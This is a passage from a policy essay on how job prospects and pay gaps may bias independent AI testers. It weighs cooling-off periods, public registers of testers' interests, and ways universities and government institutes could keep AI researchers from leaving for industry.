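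Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, but not the hope of a future job. Elizabeth Kelly was the director of the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, when NIST announced agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. She later joined Anthropic as its head of beneficial deployments. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced her work, but owning no shares would not have ruled out such influence.

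Evidence from other fields shows that the hope of a job can affect decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting.

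Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had tended to pursue their cases harder, probably to show off their skill. AI testers have some of the same motive, because finding a subtle fault shows how good they are. But the law firms were hiring people to defend their clients, whereas an AI developer would be hiring the person who had just tested its own product, which is closer to the patent examiners' position. AI companies are also recruiting heavily.

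A cooling-off period bars testers from joining a company for some time after they have assessed it. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. In AI, most inside knowledge would be out of date after a year. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that multiplies it about tenfold in a year.

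But the people most worth borrowing may refuse. A postdoc whose contract is about to end can't easily agree to stay away from the main employers in her field for a year. The institute could pay her during the ban, or limit it to the companies whose models she tested. A tenured professor with a post to go back to would lose much less, which is another reason to borrow professors for the most sensitive work.

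A public register is the cheapest of the safeguards. It should list each tester's past employers, shareholdings and outside income, and the date any job talks began. This would have covered the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic while assessing it. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect leniency only because they had records of which examiner handled which application and where examiners later worked. If testing institutes kept similar records, researchers could check in a few years whether testers had been more lenient with the companies that later hired them.

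A register cannot record a job that someone only hopes to get. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, told Tiku that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. In May he publicly pledged never to work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation, so a pledge like his may reduce a researcher's influence as well as income. He is still open to funding from AI companies if it comes through a third party.

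### Paying people to stay

Universities could try to keep their best researchers by matching company pay. The gap at the 99th percentile is about $1.5 million a year, so closing it for 100 people would cost $150 million a year. That would cover most of the top 1% of academic AI researchers in the United States, who numbered about 120 in the Census data. These amounts are based on 2021 pay, expressed in 2015 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2015, so the cost would be about $210 million a year in today's money, and the gap has probably widened.

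Most of the money would go to people who weren't about to leave. About 1.1% of academic AI researchers over 40 left for industry in 2021, so a university system that spent $150 million paying 100 of them might prevent one departure a year. Even if top researchers left at ten times that rate, each departure prevented would cost almost $14 million. Companies could also raise their offers, and higher pay would not provide the computing power that Gonzalez's colleagues would miss.

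Governments sometimes spend large sums to attract researchers. Canada is using more than $364 million in public money to recruit 64 researchers, including 48 from American institutions, according to Slashdot's *Canada Hires 48 Scholars Away From Top US Universities* (2026). The programme, which isn't limited to AI, works out to about $5.7 million per researcher, or $1.1 million a year if the money lasts for five years.

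Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that universities should not bid for star researchers. They want universities to raise student stipends and postdoc salaries and to limit the growth of pay for prominent professors. The comment appeared in *Nature* on 19 February, and Schneier reposted it on his blog in March as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

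They argue in part that teams, rather than lone geniuses, do the most important science. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers from larger collaborations consistently had more impact. This suggests that a university would be unwise to spend its whole budget on a star, though stars may still be important because a good leader can attract and improve a team.

Sanders and Schneier also cite a 2025 paper by Jurowetzki and colleagues on the "hoarding" of AI researchers. In its model, based on nearly seven million papers, highly cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. The two groups differ in both experience and citations, so the figure doesn't show the effect of experience alone, but it does support spending money on people near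 the start of their careers.

That would be much cheaper than matching the pay of star researchers. Giving an extra $50,000 a year to each of the 145 new AI PhDs who took academic jobs in the United States and Canada in 2024 would cost about $7 million a year. Extending this to five years of graduates would cost $36 million, less than a quarter of the $150 million. The rest would cover METR's yearly spending, as recorded in its accounts, almost 14 times over. An extra $50,000 may not be enough to keep someone, since some companies offer new PhDs several times a professor's salary.

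Universities can offer the freedom to publish as well as money. Schneier and his co-author cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than those that forbid it. A typical researcher earns 63% more by moving to industry. If academics accepted a similar discount, that premium would fall to about 30%. At the 99th percentile, industry would still pay about four times as much after the discount.

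They recommend following the example of Apertus, a public language model that two Swiss federal universities built with the national supercomputing centre. Its makers released the weights, training data and development process, and never intended it to compete with frontier systems. Working on such a model would teach researchers how training choices affect behaviour, and they could publish everything they learned. This work wouldn't let them check a company's claims about a closed model, so it is more useful for training evaluators than for carrying out evaluations.

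Long-term security may also persuade some people to stay. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu et al., 2026) points to the Arc Institute, a biomedical research non-profit in California that funds its scientists for renewable eight-year terms. A similar post for someone who tests AI systems would far outlast a typical postdoc and many generations of models.

Government institutes have more to change if they want to attract AI researchers. In an older survey of 254 people with AI doctorates from leading American universities, CSET, the Georgetown research group, found that 75% would consider an academic job and 68% a job at a large company, but only 31% a government job. Most said that opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research were extremely important, and they rated government below both academia and companies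 on all four. An institute could give its testers more ownership of their research at little cost by letting them publish their methods under their own names.
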